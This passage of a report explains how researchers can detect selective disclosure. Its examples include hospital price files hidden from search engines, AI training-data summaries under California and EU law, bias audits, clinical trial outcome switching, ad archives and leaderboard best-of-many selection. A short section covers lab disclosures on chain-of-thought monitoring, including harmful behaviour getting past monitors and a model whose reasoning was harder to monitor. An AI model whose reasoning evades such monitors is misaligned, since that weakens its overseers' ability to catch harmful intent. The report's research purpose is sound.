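| To send patients first to more useful information | Penn Medicine, NYU Langone, Novant | Penn Medicine only, as far as the article reports |
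| To make visitors acknowledge a disclosure statement first | Universal Health Services | No removal reported |

In all, the tag disappeared from pages covering 182 of the 307 hospitals, or 59%, after the reporters contacted their owners.

The rule already required hospitals to display their price files prominently and make them "easily accessible and without barriers", with fines of up to $300 a day. On 23 March 2021, the day after the article appeared online, CMS issued guidance against blocking search engines. The agency posted it in a technical forum about a separate price rule for insurers, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS bans coding hospitals use to hide prices from web searches*. The law firm Carlton Fields concluded in *Health Care Price Transparency* that the guidance did not apply to hospitals but showed what CMS thought of the practice. Leaders of a House of Representatives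 committee cited the Journal's findings in a 13 April letter calling for strict enforcement. Since January 2022, the amended hospital rule has required hospitals to make their price files accessible to automated searches.

### Formulas in place of prices

A hospital can also post a file that anyone can find and open but that does not contain dollar prices. The file might instead give an insurer's price as "55% of charges" or refer to a fee schedule. Such files help explain why only 18% of the hospitals in PatientRightsAdvocate.org's September 2026 report gave dollar prices for at least half of their items. Calculating a price from many of the formulas required further information, which the hospital had not provided in most of the cases the group reviewed.

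Hospitals reply that some of their contracts set prices by formula, and CMS guidance allows them to post the formula. If an insurer pays 55% of what the hospital bills for a stay, the price depends on how long the patient stays and what treatment they need, so no single figure exists in advance.

This is a good reason for publishing a formula, but not for leaving out the information needed to use it. If the file lists a scan at $3,000, anyone can work out that 55% of charges is $1,650. If the formula refers to a fee schedule that only the hospital and the insurer have, nobody else can calculate the price. A researcher can count how many prices an outsider could get from public information. Suppose that out of 1,000 items in a file, 300 have dollar prices, 400 have percentages of list prices in the same file, and 300 refer to a private fee schedule. Only 30% of the items have dollar prices,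 but an outsider could get prices for 70%. The hospital would fail a test that required dollar prices for half of its items, even though a software company could use most of the file.

The Patients Deserve Price Tags Act, which a Senate committee approved by 21 votes to 1 in July 2026, would require hospitals to post prices in dollars and disclose the information needed to calculate them.

### Telling strategy from accident

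An outsider can't observe a motive, but deliberate obscurity, carelessness and real complexity should leave different patterns.

If organisations hide information deliberately, those with the most to hide should do it most often. A hospital with high prices, for example, loses more from comparison than a cheap one. Researchers could download the blocked price files through their direct links and check whether those hospitals charged more than similar hospitals that had not used the tag. They could also compare how often the tag appears on price pages and on other pages, such as those about parking. If it appeared on 5% of both, its use on price pages would be weak evidence that hospitals were hiding prices. The parking pages should be about as new as the price pages, since a new page may carry the tag only because it is unfinished.

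The pattern within a chain can also help show whether the tag was a mistake. UPMC removed the tag from price pages for two of its 40 hospitals. A policy of hiding prices would probably have affected more of them, so a mistake is plausible. But UPMC had also left insurers' negotiated prices out of its data, which a stray tag cannot explain. Where a whole chain uses the tag, the researcher should count it as one decision, since a single web template may have put it on every page.

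Removing the tag after a complaint is weaker evidence of a mistake than it seems, because an organisation caught hiding a page has as much reason to fix it as one that blocked it by accident. Suppose half of the blocked pages were mistakes, and that organisations would fix 90% of the mistakes when a reporter called but remove only 40% of the deliberate blocks. Mistakes would then account for 69% of the pages where the tag was removed and 14% of those where it was kept. On these invented figures, keeping the tag is stronger evidence that a block was deliberate than removing it is that the block was a mistake. Penn Medicine gave a reason for using the tag and then removed it anyway, which is more revealing than keeping or removing it alone. Researchers should check again some months later, in case the organisation has blocked the page in another way.

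It also helps to compare the document with similar information the same organisation publishes when clarity is in its interest. If a hospital's online price estimator gives $640 for a scan under one insurance plan, but its price file gives only an unusable formula for the same scan and plan, complexity is a poor explanation for the missing figure.

### Training-data summaries in California

Early versions of California's AB 2013 would have required developers to publish "a description" of their training data. According to Shen and colleagues, legislators weakened this to a "high-level summary" after opponents raised concerns about trade secrets, vague definitions and technical feasibility, and later allowed developers to give the number of data points in general ranges.

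The statute lists 12 items that the summary must cover, which the law firm Goodwin sets out in Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). OpenAI's whole disclosure, OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, is a few short paragraphs:

| Item in the statute | What OpenAI discloses |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, data from partners, users and human trainers; no names |
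| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | They help systems "better understand human language and the world" |
| Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" |
| Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| Copyright, trademark or patent protection | Some data "may be protected by copyright"; some is in the public domain |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | It accesses some data through partners |
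| Personal information | Some data may include it |
| Aggregate consumer information | Some data may include it |
| Cleaning and processing, and their purpose | "A variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy; steps to reduce personal information |
| Collection period | From about 2018, and continuing |
| Date of first use | 2021 |
| Synthetic data | Yes |

Goodwin concludes that OpenAI mentions all 12 items. OpenAI would therefore get a perfect score under a rubric that credits any mention, but a much lower score under one that requires definite answers. OpenAI gives dates and confirms that it uses synthetic data, but it doesn't say whether it bought or licensed any data, and it doesn't name any datasets.

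Anthropic's summary follows the statute's list item by item and is the most detailed of the three that Shen and colleagues examined. Anthropic says it collects public web pages with a general-purpose crawler (a program that copies pages automatically), that personal information is "incidentally" present in data from the internet, and that it uses tools to obscure sensitive data where appropriate. But it doesn't name its datasets either. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, including those in Ads, Search, YouTube and Gemini. Google acknowledges that its datasets may contain copyrighted material, "used under applicable licenses or pursuant to law", and that some contain personal or aggregate consumer information. Because the statement doesn't separate the services, a reader can't tell which data went into which product.

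Anthropic's document is the easiest of the three to check against the statute. None of them would tell an illustrator whether a company had trained on a particular drawing, and a fuller answer to the same 12 questions might not either. Shen and colleagues call this a specification gap, meaning that a law's aims need more information than the law makes companies disclose. They matched the aims of data transparency laws with the least disclosure that would serve each one:

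| Aim | Least disclosure needed | Does AB 2013 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Learn whether training data include personal information | Description of the data and how the developer collected them | Yes |
| Check whether one's own name and likeness are in the data | A way to query the dataset | No |
| Protect a creator's copyright | A way to query the dataset | No |
| Judge whether the data represent a population fairly | A large random sample, or all the data | No |

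Task tests can reveal this gap. If nobody can complete a task using a summary that answers every question in full, the law is at fault, and pressing the company to comply better won't help. To distinguish this problem from poor compliance, the researcher can write an ideal summary, with invented details, and give it to a second group of testers. If people can complete a task with the ideal summary but not the real one, the company left out information they needed.

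Developers have a strong incentive to stay vague. A detailed summary could help copyright owners sue, while the penalty for breaking AB 2013 is at most $2,500 per violation. Shen and colleagues think a developer could rationally choose to break the law rather than expose itself to larger claims. Goodwin expects other companies to base their summaries on those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so early vagueness may also spread.

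### xAI's lawsuit

xAI argues that even a summary forces it to reveal too much. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and trade secrets can count as property. xAI maintains that its choice of datasets is a trade secret and that publishing even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect.

Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that the claim depends partly on whether the company could reasonably expect secrecy when it developed the information. AB 2013 covers systems released since January 2022, more than two years before it became law, and this helps xAI. But the company must also show that the law would force it to reveal something valuable. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted summaries without apparent difficulty, and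 if California accepts those, xAI would probably have to explain why a similar summary would do it more harm. xAI has itself posted a disclosure that names only broad groups of data, according to the newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

xAI's other main argument is that the law compels it to speak, contrary to the First Amendment. American courts are fairly tolerant of laws that make businesses disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about their products. xAI wants the court to apply the strictest test instead, under which California would have to prove that it has a compelling interest and that the law is closely fitted to it. California replies that the summaries are factual product information that helps people compare AI systems, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

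On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He applied a test of intermediate strictness and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, partly because it relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). But he also found that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law during the case, so the constitutional questions could remain open whichever side wins.

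Sokhansanj argues that xAI's free-speech theory, if courts accepted it, would call into question laws that cover more than training data, including SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A win for California could also create problems for researchers. The state is defending AB 2013 partly on the ground that it requires only high-level descriptions, and the more weight a court gives that defence, the harder it will be to argue later that a vague summary breaks the law.

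### The EU's template

The EU gives developers less freedom because they must fill in an official form. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires them to name large public datasets, identify their web crawlers, and name any general-purpose models on the market that they used to produce synthetic data. They must also list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. A small company may instead list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

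The Commission made concessions to protect trade secrets. A developer only has to tick "Yes" or "No" for whether it has commercial licences from copyright owners, and then tick the types of content they cover. It reports the amount of text, images, audio and video in three very broad bands, and does not have to disclose the mix of sources or individual works. The specification gap is therefore narrower than in California, but it remains. The Commission wants the summary to help copyright owners exercise their rights, but a writer can't use it to check whether a developer trained on a particular book.

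Blankvoort and colleagues turned the template into 242 questions, with 0, half or full marks for each and more weight for the important ones. They found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI by January 2026, although the duty had applied to new models since August 2025. They scored the five documents they did find, including Microsoft's unlabelled file:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
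|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik (SpeakLeash) | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33% | 25% |

Transparency here covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, while usefulness covers accessibility and how easily the intended readers can understand the document. The high scores show that a developer can fill in the template well, at least if it is already fairly open about its data. Bielik lost marks for referring readers to other papers for details of its data sources. When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

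The team counted optional fields as if they were mandatory, so the scores are not compliance rates. They also don't measure how much a reader learns. Bria, for example, could score well with a short answer because it trained its model only on licensed data, about which the template requires little. The two assessors recorded no disagreements, but one scored each document and the other then went over the scores with the first, which is weaker evidence of reliability than two independent sets of scores. The team also judged usefulness by inspecting the documents instead of giving people tasks to do with them.

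Larger developers began to publish as the penalties approached. OpenAI's first summary for GPT-5.5 is dated 29 July 2026, four days before the Commission gained the power to fine developers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission also gained the power to restrict their models' access to the market at that time. This timing fits the idea that incentives affect disclosure, although companies often finish paperwork just before a deadline.

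OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated the day before the model's release in the EU, is much more informative than its California page. It names Common Crawl, identifies the company's crawler as GPTBot, and lists three earlier GPT models that produced synthetic data. OpenAI was therefore able to give details that its California page, which covers all its systems together, leaves out. But several people who might use the EU summary would still have trouble with it:

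| Reader | Question | What the summary offers |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT user | Did OpenAI train on my chats? | "No" in one box, then "Yes" in the next |
| Website owner | Did OpenAI scrape my site? | Kinds of site, but no domain names |
| Journalist | Did my publisher license my articles? | Neither "Yes" nor "No", but an added box marked "Other" |
| Researcher | How much text did OpenAI use? | More than 10 trillion tokens, with no upper limit |

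The two answers about chats are consistent, but users have to read the form closely to see that. The first box covers conversations with the model itself. The second covers OpenAI's other products, and there the company says it may train on ChatGPT conversations, depending on the user's settings. A user who stopped at "No" would get the wrong answer, which a task test would detect but a completeness score would not. The summary also dates OpenAI's crawled data from about March 2013, before the company existed, while OpenAI's California page says it began collecting data in 2018. The two dates may refer to different things, but neither document explains the difference.

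The missing domain names are the most serious omission, because the template calls for them and gives "example.com" as an example. OpenAI could argue that the Commission's notice also describes the list as a summary "in a summarised narrative form". It probably can't argue that it is unable to list domains, since it reports filtering its data by domain, using a US government list of piracy sites. The summary is specific about that list and about how website owners can tell GPTBot not to crawl their sites, which reflects well on the company, but general about which sites OpenAI scraped and what it licensed, where details might help a copyright owner or a competitor. This pattern suggests a deliberate choice, though the aim could be to protect trade secrets or to avoid lawsuits. The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly and require changes, so it could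 decide whether describing the kinds of site is enough.

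## Detecting that only the favourable results were published

Readers can see the gaps in OpenAI's EU summary because the template has a box for every answer. When a company chooses which test results to publish, no template shows what it left out, so a researcher needs some other reason to expect that some are missing.

### What readers can infer from silence

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that companies would gain nothing by hiding bad results. Suppose every company knows its own safety score, the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and nobody can publish a false one. If no company publishes, customers assume that each has the average score, 0.5, so every company above 0.5 does better by publishing. The silent companies now average 0.25, so those above 0.25 publish as well. The average of the rest falls to 0.125, and so on, until customers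 assume that any silent company has the worst possible score. Economists call this unravelling, and if it worked in practice, disclosure mandates would hardly be necessary.

Ronald Dye, an accounting theorist, showed in 1985 why customers' suspicion of silence may not push all companies with results to publish them. Some companies have no result to publish and can't prove it. Customers can't tell whether a silent company did badly or never ran the test, so they don't assume the worst, and companies with bad results can hide among the untested ones.

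Suppose 75% of companies have a result. Let *t* be the lowest score that anyone publishes. A company that scores exactly *t* gains nothing either way, so *t* must equal the average score that customers expect from a silent company. The silent companies are the 25% without a result, whose true scores average 0.5, and the tested companies below *t*, whose scores average *t*/2:

*t* = (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75*t* × *t*/2) / (0.25 + 0.75*t*)

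This simplifies to 3*t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, which gives *t* = 1/3. Out of 100 companies, 50 publish, 25 have nothing to publish and 25 are hiding a score below 1/3. Half of the silent companies are therefore hiding a score. The published scores average 0.67, although the true average is 0.5.

The answer changes with the share of companies that have a result:

| Companies with a result | Lowest score published | Companies hiding a result | Chance that a silent company is hiding one |
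|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 25% | 50% |
| 95% | 0.18 | 17% | 78% |

If *q* is the share with a result, the last column is 1 − √(1 − *q*). A company's silence is more suspicious the more likely it is that the company ran the test. A researcher who can show that the company ran it rules out the innocent explanation for the silence. A law that requires every company to either run the test or state that it did not also rules out that explanation.

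The model also leaves out costs that real companies face. Wright and colleagues cite economic research in which firms report on themselves only when doing so costs them less than withholding. An employer's bias audit can become evidence in a discrimination case, so an employer may withhold a middling or even fairly good result. Unravelling also requires an audience that notices when a result is missing, and few job applicants look for a bias audit before they apply.

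### Results that stop at a threshold

If companies withhold results that fall on the unfavourable side of a threshold, the number of published results should drop sharply there. For hiring software, the threshold is an impact ratio of 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, but American employment lawyers have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Such a ratio can draw the attention of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles these complaints, or help someone who sues.

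The Cornell study found 18 audit reports on employers' websites, but some employers had posted the same report, so there were 13 different ones. Those 13 contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8.

Other evidence suggests that hiring tools in general do worse. In the companion study, which also produced the accounts of finished audits that employers never posted, auditors said that in their experience many, if not most, tools on the market fall below the four-fifths threshold. Wright and colleagues also learned of an employer that posted its audit but took it down before their search began. A copy archived by other researchers shows ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. The employer did not reply when the team asked why it removed the audit, and it may simply have stopped using the tool in New York.

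Withholding unfavourable results could be a rational choice. The fine for breaking the law is at most $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 over a year, while a federal discrimination case could cost far more. The researchers also knew of no complaint to the city at the time.

All of this is consistent with employers hiding bad audits, but it doesn't prove that they did. Software vendors know about the four-fifths rule and have good reason to adjust their tools until the tools pass. Employers with a poor result may have dropped the tool, which is what the law's supporters wanted. Measurement errors could also have raised the ratios. The researchers consider it possible but unlikely that almost no employer in their sample used a tool with a ratio below 0.8.

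The 386 ratios also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Each employer decides whether to post a whole report, so the ratios come from only 13 decisions to publish. The most-selected group in any comparison has a ratio of 1 by definition, so if the 386 include those groups, some of the ratios could never have been low. Auditors may also leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and 20% of the ratios were missing for this reason. Ratios for small groups vary the most by chance, so leaving them out probably removes some of the lowest.

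A clean report, with none of its 30 ratios below 0.8, should be hard to get. If each ratio had an independent 5% chance of falling below 0.8, only 21% of reports (0.95^30) would be clean. The ratios within a report are related, so the true share would be higher, but even the owner of a fairly good tool could have a reason to keep the audit private.

A better test would use the full distribution of published ratios. Suppose that 30 fell between 0.80 and 0.85 and only three between 0.75 and 0.80. Nothing about hiring makes 0.8 a natural boundary, so a drop that sharp would show that people were responding to the rule. It would not show whether vendors had adjusted their tools to move ratios from 0.79 to 0.81 or employers had hidden the 0.79s, because both leave the same gap. The auditors could settle this without naming clients by stating how many audits they completed under the law and how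 many of those contained a ratio below 0.8. If half of the completed audits contained such a ratio and hardly any of the posted audits did, employers would have to be withholding unfavourable audits.

### Comparing what was promised with what was reported

Medical researchers can often tell which results are missing, because a trial's organisers list what they will measure in a public register, and sometimes in a published protocol, before the trial starts. They usually list one or two primary outcomes, such as deaths within a year, and several secondary ones, such as pain or days in hospital. Outcome switching occurs when the final article leaves out some of these outcomes or adds new ones without explanation.

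Switching matters because the more outcomes a trial measures, the more likely it is that at least one will look favourable by luck. Suppose a drug has no effect and a trial measures 14 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking statistically significant by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^14, or 51%. Organisers who can choose their main outcome after seeing the results can therefore report a success about half the time, even though the drug doesn't work.

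In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each trial, a researcher looked for a protocol dated before the trial began or, if there was none, used the register entry from before that date. The researcher listed every planned outcome and searched the article and its appendices for each one. A second researcher checked the work, and then a senior team member repeated it. Checking each trial took between one and seven hours.

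| | Number planned | Reported as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcomes | 97 | 74 (76%) |
| Secondary outcomes | 818 | 450 (55%) |

The articles also contained 365 new outcomes that the authors had not declared as new, more than five per trial. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had a discrepancy that broke reporting guidelines all five journals had endorsed. The team accepted any change that the article declared, since trial organisers often have good reasons to change a plan. The 87% therefore includes only trials with undeclared changes, some of them minor. In 13 trials (19%), a planned primary outcome did not appear anywhere in the article.

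The team sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, while *The Lancet* printed 80% of those it received, after an average of 150 days. The team had also put its marking sheets online so that authors and editors could contest them. It knows of two errors among the 756 discrepancies it recorded.

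*Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* (Forbes, Lackey and colleagues, 2026) used the version history of ClinicalTrials.gov to compare the first and latest entries for 54 trials. The organisers had substantially changed the outcomes in 51 of them, and in 26 the change affected a primary outcome in a way likely to alter how people interpret the trial. In 50 of the 51, the changes came after the primary completion date, when the organisers could have seen the data. For about 90% of the 51 trials, the organisers disclosed the changes in neither the register nor the article. Anyone who compared an article only with the current register entry would miss a change that the organisers had made in both.

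These figures include harmless edits. The most common kind of change in the sleep trials made an outcome's definition clearer or more specific, and organisers may have made some of these changes when they prepared their results for the register. It is hard to tell a clarification from a new outcome, and two assessors who judged how serious the changes were reached a kappa of only 0.52. Yet a change of definition can greatly alter a trial's result. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding. Under one definition the difference between the treatments was highly significant, and under another there was almost none.

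One way to tell bias from untidiness is to check whether the changes tend to favour significant findings. If organisers changed outcomes without regard to the results, the changes should favour significance about half the time. Prieto and colleagues cite a study of trials in leading journals in which 54 of the 82 major discrepancies that could be assessed (66%) favoured significance. If you tossed a coin 82 times, you would get 54 or more heads in about one of every 350 attempts. In *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, a study of journals on digestive and liver disease, the count was 32 of 56 (57%), and coin tosses would give a count at least that high in about one of every six attempts. The comparison with a coin is rough because some changes favour neither side, but the first result is good evidence of selection and the second is weak evidence.

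The same method works for an AI developer that has said in advance which tests it will run. The researcher saves the safety framework that was in force before a model's release, lists each test the developer promised in it, then checks the system card and marks each test as reported, changed with an explanation, or missing. The method fails if the promises are as vague as many of those the SaferAI team found, because a commitment to "appropriate evaluations" doesn't name any test the researcher can check for.

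### Looking in the disclosure for things seen elsewhere

Researchers can sometimes collect their own sample of what a disclosure should contain. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to keep a public, searchable archive of the advertisements they show. A researcher can use a platform as an ordinary person would, record the advertisements that appear, and look for them in its archive. The share found there is an estimate of how complete the archive is that doesn't depend on any figure from the company.

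Researchers from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, and its partner CheckFirst tested 12 archives this way between December 2023 and January 2024 for *Full Disclosure* (2024). According to Doerrer, who covered the study for Campaign Asia, they collected 10 advertisements on each platform for 10 days and then searched for them in the archives. They also repeated searches over several days to see whether the results were stable.

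The team concluded that no archive was fully functional. It found missing data and inaccuracies in Pinterest's archive, and gaps and errors in TikTok's, which otherwise looked robust. Advertisements on Booking.com were very hard to match to their archive entries. X offered a slow-loading spreadsheet file instead of a searchable page. Mozilla did not check whether details such as who had paid for an advertisement were true, and it left legal compliance for regulators to judge.

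A sample of this kind can reveal a large gap but not rule out a small one. If the archive is missing 3% of the advertisements the platform showed, a researcher who records 100 advertisements still has about a 5% chance (0.97^100) of finding all of them in the archive. The sample also includes only what the platform chose to show the researchers' accounts. Advertisements aimed at pensioners or at one region may never reach those accounts, so a study needs accounts with different ages, places and interests.

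Items may be missing because the archive is faulty rather than selective. *Facebook Ads Monitor* (2020) collected about 100,000 political advertisements from Facebook's archive for Brazil and reported that advertisements appeared in and disappeared from the archive every day. The researchers ran a hundred extra searches with random words to see what they had missed, but still could not work out the total. A researcher should therefore search for a missing advertisement again on later days before counting it as absent, and compare the missing advertisements with those that were found. If 5% of shoe advertisements are missing but 40% of advertisements for fraudulent investment schemes are, selective publication is a more likely explanation than a technical fault, unless the platform deletes advertisements from the archive when it bans the advertiser.

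Regulators can combine this kind of testing with evidence that outsiders can't obtain. The European Commission opened a case against TikTok in February 2024 and announced in May 2025 that the company's advertising archive appeared to break the DSA. The Commission had analysed internal company documents, tested TikTok's tools and interviewed experts, according to Lacourt's *European Commission preliminarily findings* (2025). TikTok then made commitments, which the Commission accepted on 5 December 2025. They include showing each advertisement in full as it appears to users, with its web links, and updating the archive within 24 hours, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission accepted TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under Digital Services Act*. The commitments are binding for five years, according to MLex's *TikTok's commitments under DSA published in EU's Official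 Journal* (2026).

According to Germany's telecommunications regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2025), the Commission fined X €120 million on the same day for three breaches of the DSA, one of which concerned advertising transparency. The promise to show advertisements as they appear to users should make future matching tests easier, because researchers will be comparing advertisements in the same form.

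Internal tests happen in private, so little of a developer's safety work leaves traces that an outsider could collect in this way. But if an outside laboratory announces that it tested a model before release, or a former employee describes an experiment in an interview, the researcher can look for that work in the system card. These cases aren't a random sample, so they can show that a developer left something out but not how often it does so.

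### Comparing companies and successive reports

Companies often explain a missing figure by saying that nobody can measure it well yet. That explanation is much weaker if a competitor has published the figure. In the model at the start of this section, the competitor's report leads readers to believe that more companies have a result, which makes silence more suspicious. If readers' estimate of the share of companies that can measure something rises from 50% to 95%, the chance that a silent company is hiding a result rises from 29% to 78%.

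Companies' reports can differ considerably even when a law prescribes their contents, as the DSA does for online platforms. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) compared eight services' content moderation reports. Some had no substantial gaps, while others gave accuracy figures by country but not by language, or left out totals. Several services also reported fewer actions of one kind than they had entered in a separate database, so comparing a company's disclosures with each other can reveal omissions.

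In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) compared what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish about their models' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Developers use monitoring software to scan this text for signs of harmful intentions. Davies and Bearman chose five things a developer could report and marked each company's disclosure of each one as full, partial or absent. All three companies fully reported how much better a monitor does when it can read the chain of thought than when it sees only the model's actions, and partially reported the other four.

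The three companies' disclosures differ more than their marks do. Only Google DeepMind reports the kind of score the researchers recommend for how readable the text is. Anthropic and OpenAI publish results from tests of whether the text reflects the reasoning the model actually used, although they define and measure this differently. Google DeepMind doesn't systematically report such tests in its safety reports, but it has published separate research on the subject, which was enough for a partial mark. All three report how much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor, but their figures come from different tests, so nobody can rank them.

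Davies and Bearman point out that at least one developer has reported on each item, and conclude that every developer could report on all of them. This follows for the one item on which all three developers have full marks. For the other items, it shows only that developers can publish something. Google DeepMind's missing test results are a good reason to ask the company whether it ran such tests on its latest model, but not evidence that the results were bad.

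Readers can compare a company's reports with its own earlier ones. OpenAI first published the monitoring comparison in its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026 and repeated it for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reported that the model's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models. A company that keeps publishing a measure after it turns unfavourable gives readers some reason to trust its earlier good results. Companies also drop figures, as AI21 Labs did in 2025 with the size of its training data.

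To look for dropped tests systematically, the researcher makes a table with a row for every test that has ever appeared in a company's system cards and a column for every model. This invented example gives the share of cases in which each model failed:

| Test | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 0% | Dropped; card explains that the test is now too easy | Accept, if the scores support it |
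| B | 12% | 19% | Dropped without explanation | Ask the company; rerun the test if possible |
| C | 7% | 6% | 2%, on a revised version | Don't compare with earlier models |
| D | Not listed | Not listed | 3% | Ask whether the company ran it on Model 2 |

Developers have good reasons to retire tests. A test that every model passes no longer distinguishes between them, and new abilities require new tests. Test B is suspicious because it disappeared just after the results got worse. A single case could be a coincidence, so the researcher should count across many tests and companies. If developers drop 30% of the tests on which the last model did worse than its predecessor, and 10% of those on which it did better, the results probably influence which tests they drop. Tests that are too easy will mostly be in the second group, so legitimate retirement is less likely to explain the higher rate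 in the first.

Some tests are public, and the researcher can run those without the company's answer. Anyone with access to Model 3 could run Test B and see whether the failure rate had risen again. But the released product may include filters that were absent from the developer's own test, and that alone could make the two results differ.

### Reporting the best of many tries

A company can publish a true result from a test that everyone knows about and still mislead readers, if it ran the test many times and kept the best score. Suppose a developer makes ten versions of a model that are equally good. Their scores will differ a little by luck. The standard deviation measures the typical size of that luck, and if the scores follow the usual bell curve, 93.3% of single tries fall below a point 1.5 standard deviations above the average. The chance that all ten do is 0.933^10, or 50%. The best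 of ten equal versions therefore has an even chance of scoring at least 1.5 standard deviations above what any of them deserves. The average for the best score rises quickly at first and then slowly:

| Equal versions tried | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average best score, in standard deviations above the true level | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.25 |

The best-known example comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, and developers advertise high rankings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers could test many unreleased versions on the site under false names, see the scores in private and publish only the best one. They collected a sample of the site's contests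 between January and March 2025, identified the disguised models, and counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with both companies and submits its own models to the site.

To test how much luck affects scores, the team submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which operates the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped, so the two scores were not really different. That is correct, but a developer could exploit this chance difference by publishing the 1,069 and discarding the 1,052. The margins were about 21 points either way. If these are 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of ten identical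 copies would score about 17 points too high on average.

The two sides disagreed more sharply about the total effect. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation and reported a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage, but about 50 points from 20 versions in another. These figures can't both describe the same simulation, because testing more versions can only raise the expected best score. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the amount of variation arbitrarily, and put the true gain at about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes. By the table above, that implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is plausible when each version has collected that many votes. The 100-point figure would require a standard deviation of about 65.

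However, the versions that developers test are not identical, and some of the gain from choosing among them is real. When the team submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, the versions scored 1,097 and 1,059. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. The share of the winner's lead that is real depends on how much scores vary because of quality and how much because of luck. If quality and luck each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the scores have a standard deviation of about 14, and the best of ten versions will score about 22 points above the average on average. Half of that expected lead comes from better quality, and half comes from luck that will disappear in a new test.

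Versions of one model also tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so testing 27 of them is less likely to produce a large lead by luck than 27 unrelated tries. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related versions raise the standard for a convincing lead by as much as 5 to 19 independent tries would, depending on how similar the versions are. Outsiders rarely know how many versions a company tried, so Yang and Chen ask how many hidden tries there could have been with the published lead still convincing. In a simplified example, the tries are independent and each has a 0.5% chance of producing a lead that large by luck alone. With ten tries, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995^10, or 4.9%, just under the usual 5% limit. With eleven it is 5.4%, so the lead is convincing only if the company tried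 ten versions or fewer.

On a different ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, 391 of the 394 examined leads of one model over the next were too small to be convincing, even if each company had tried only one version. Hidden selection matters for the few leads that would otherwise be convincing.

Arena has since changed how it treats the scores but not the private testing. In its 2025 reply, it promised to mark some scores as provisional until a model had collected 2,000 new votes after its release. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, applies a similar label to any publicly released model that a developer first tested anonymously, until it has "enough fresh votes". New votes correct scores that were high by luck, because they don't depend on which version the company picked. But developers may still test as many versions as the site can handle and see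 the results privately. A later version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps both rules.

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every score, including those of losing versions, and to limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, complained that LMArena ignored the unpublished scores in its first response, though they would help outsiders judge how well each company builds models. LMArena says its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and is open to every developer.

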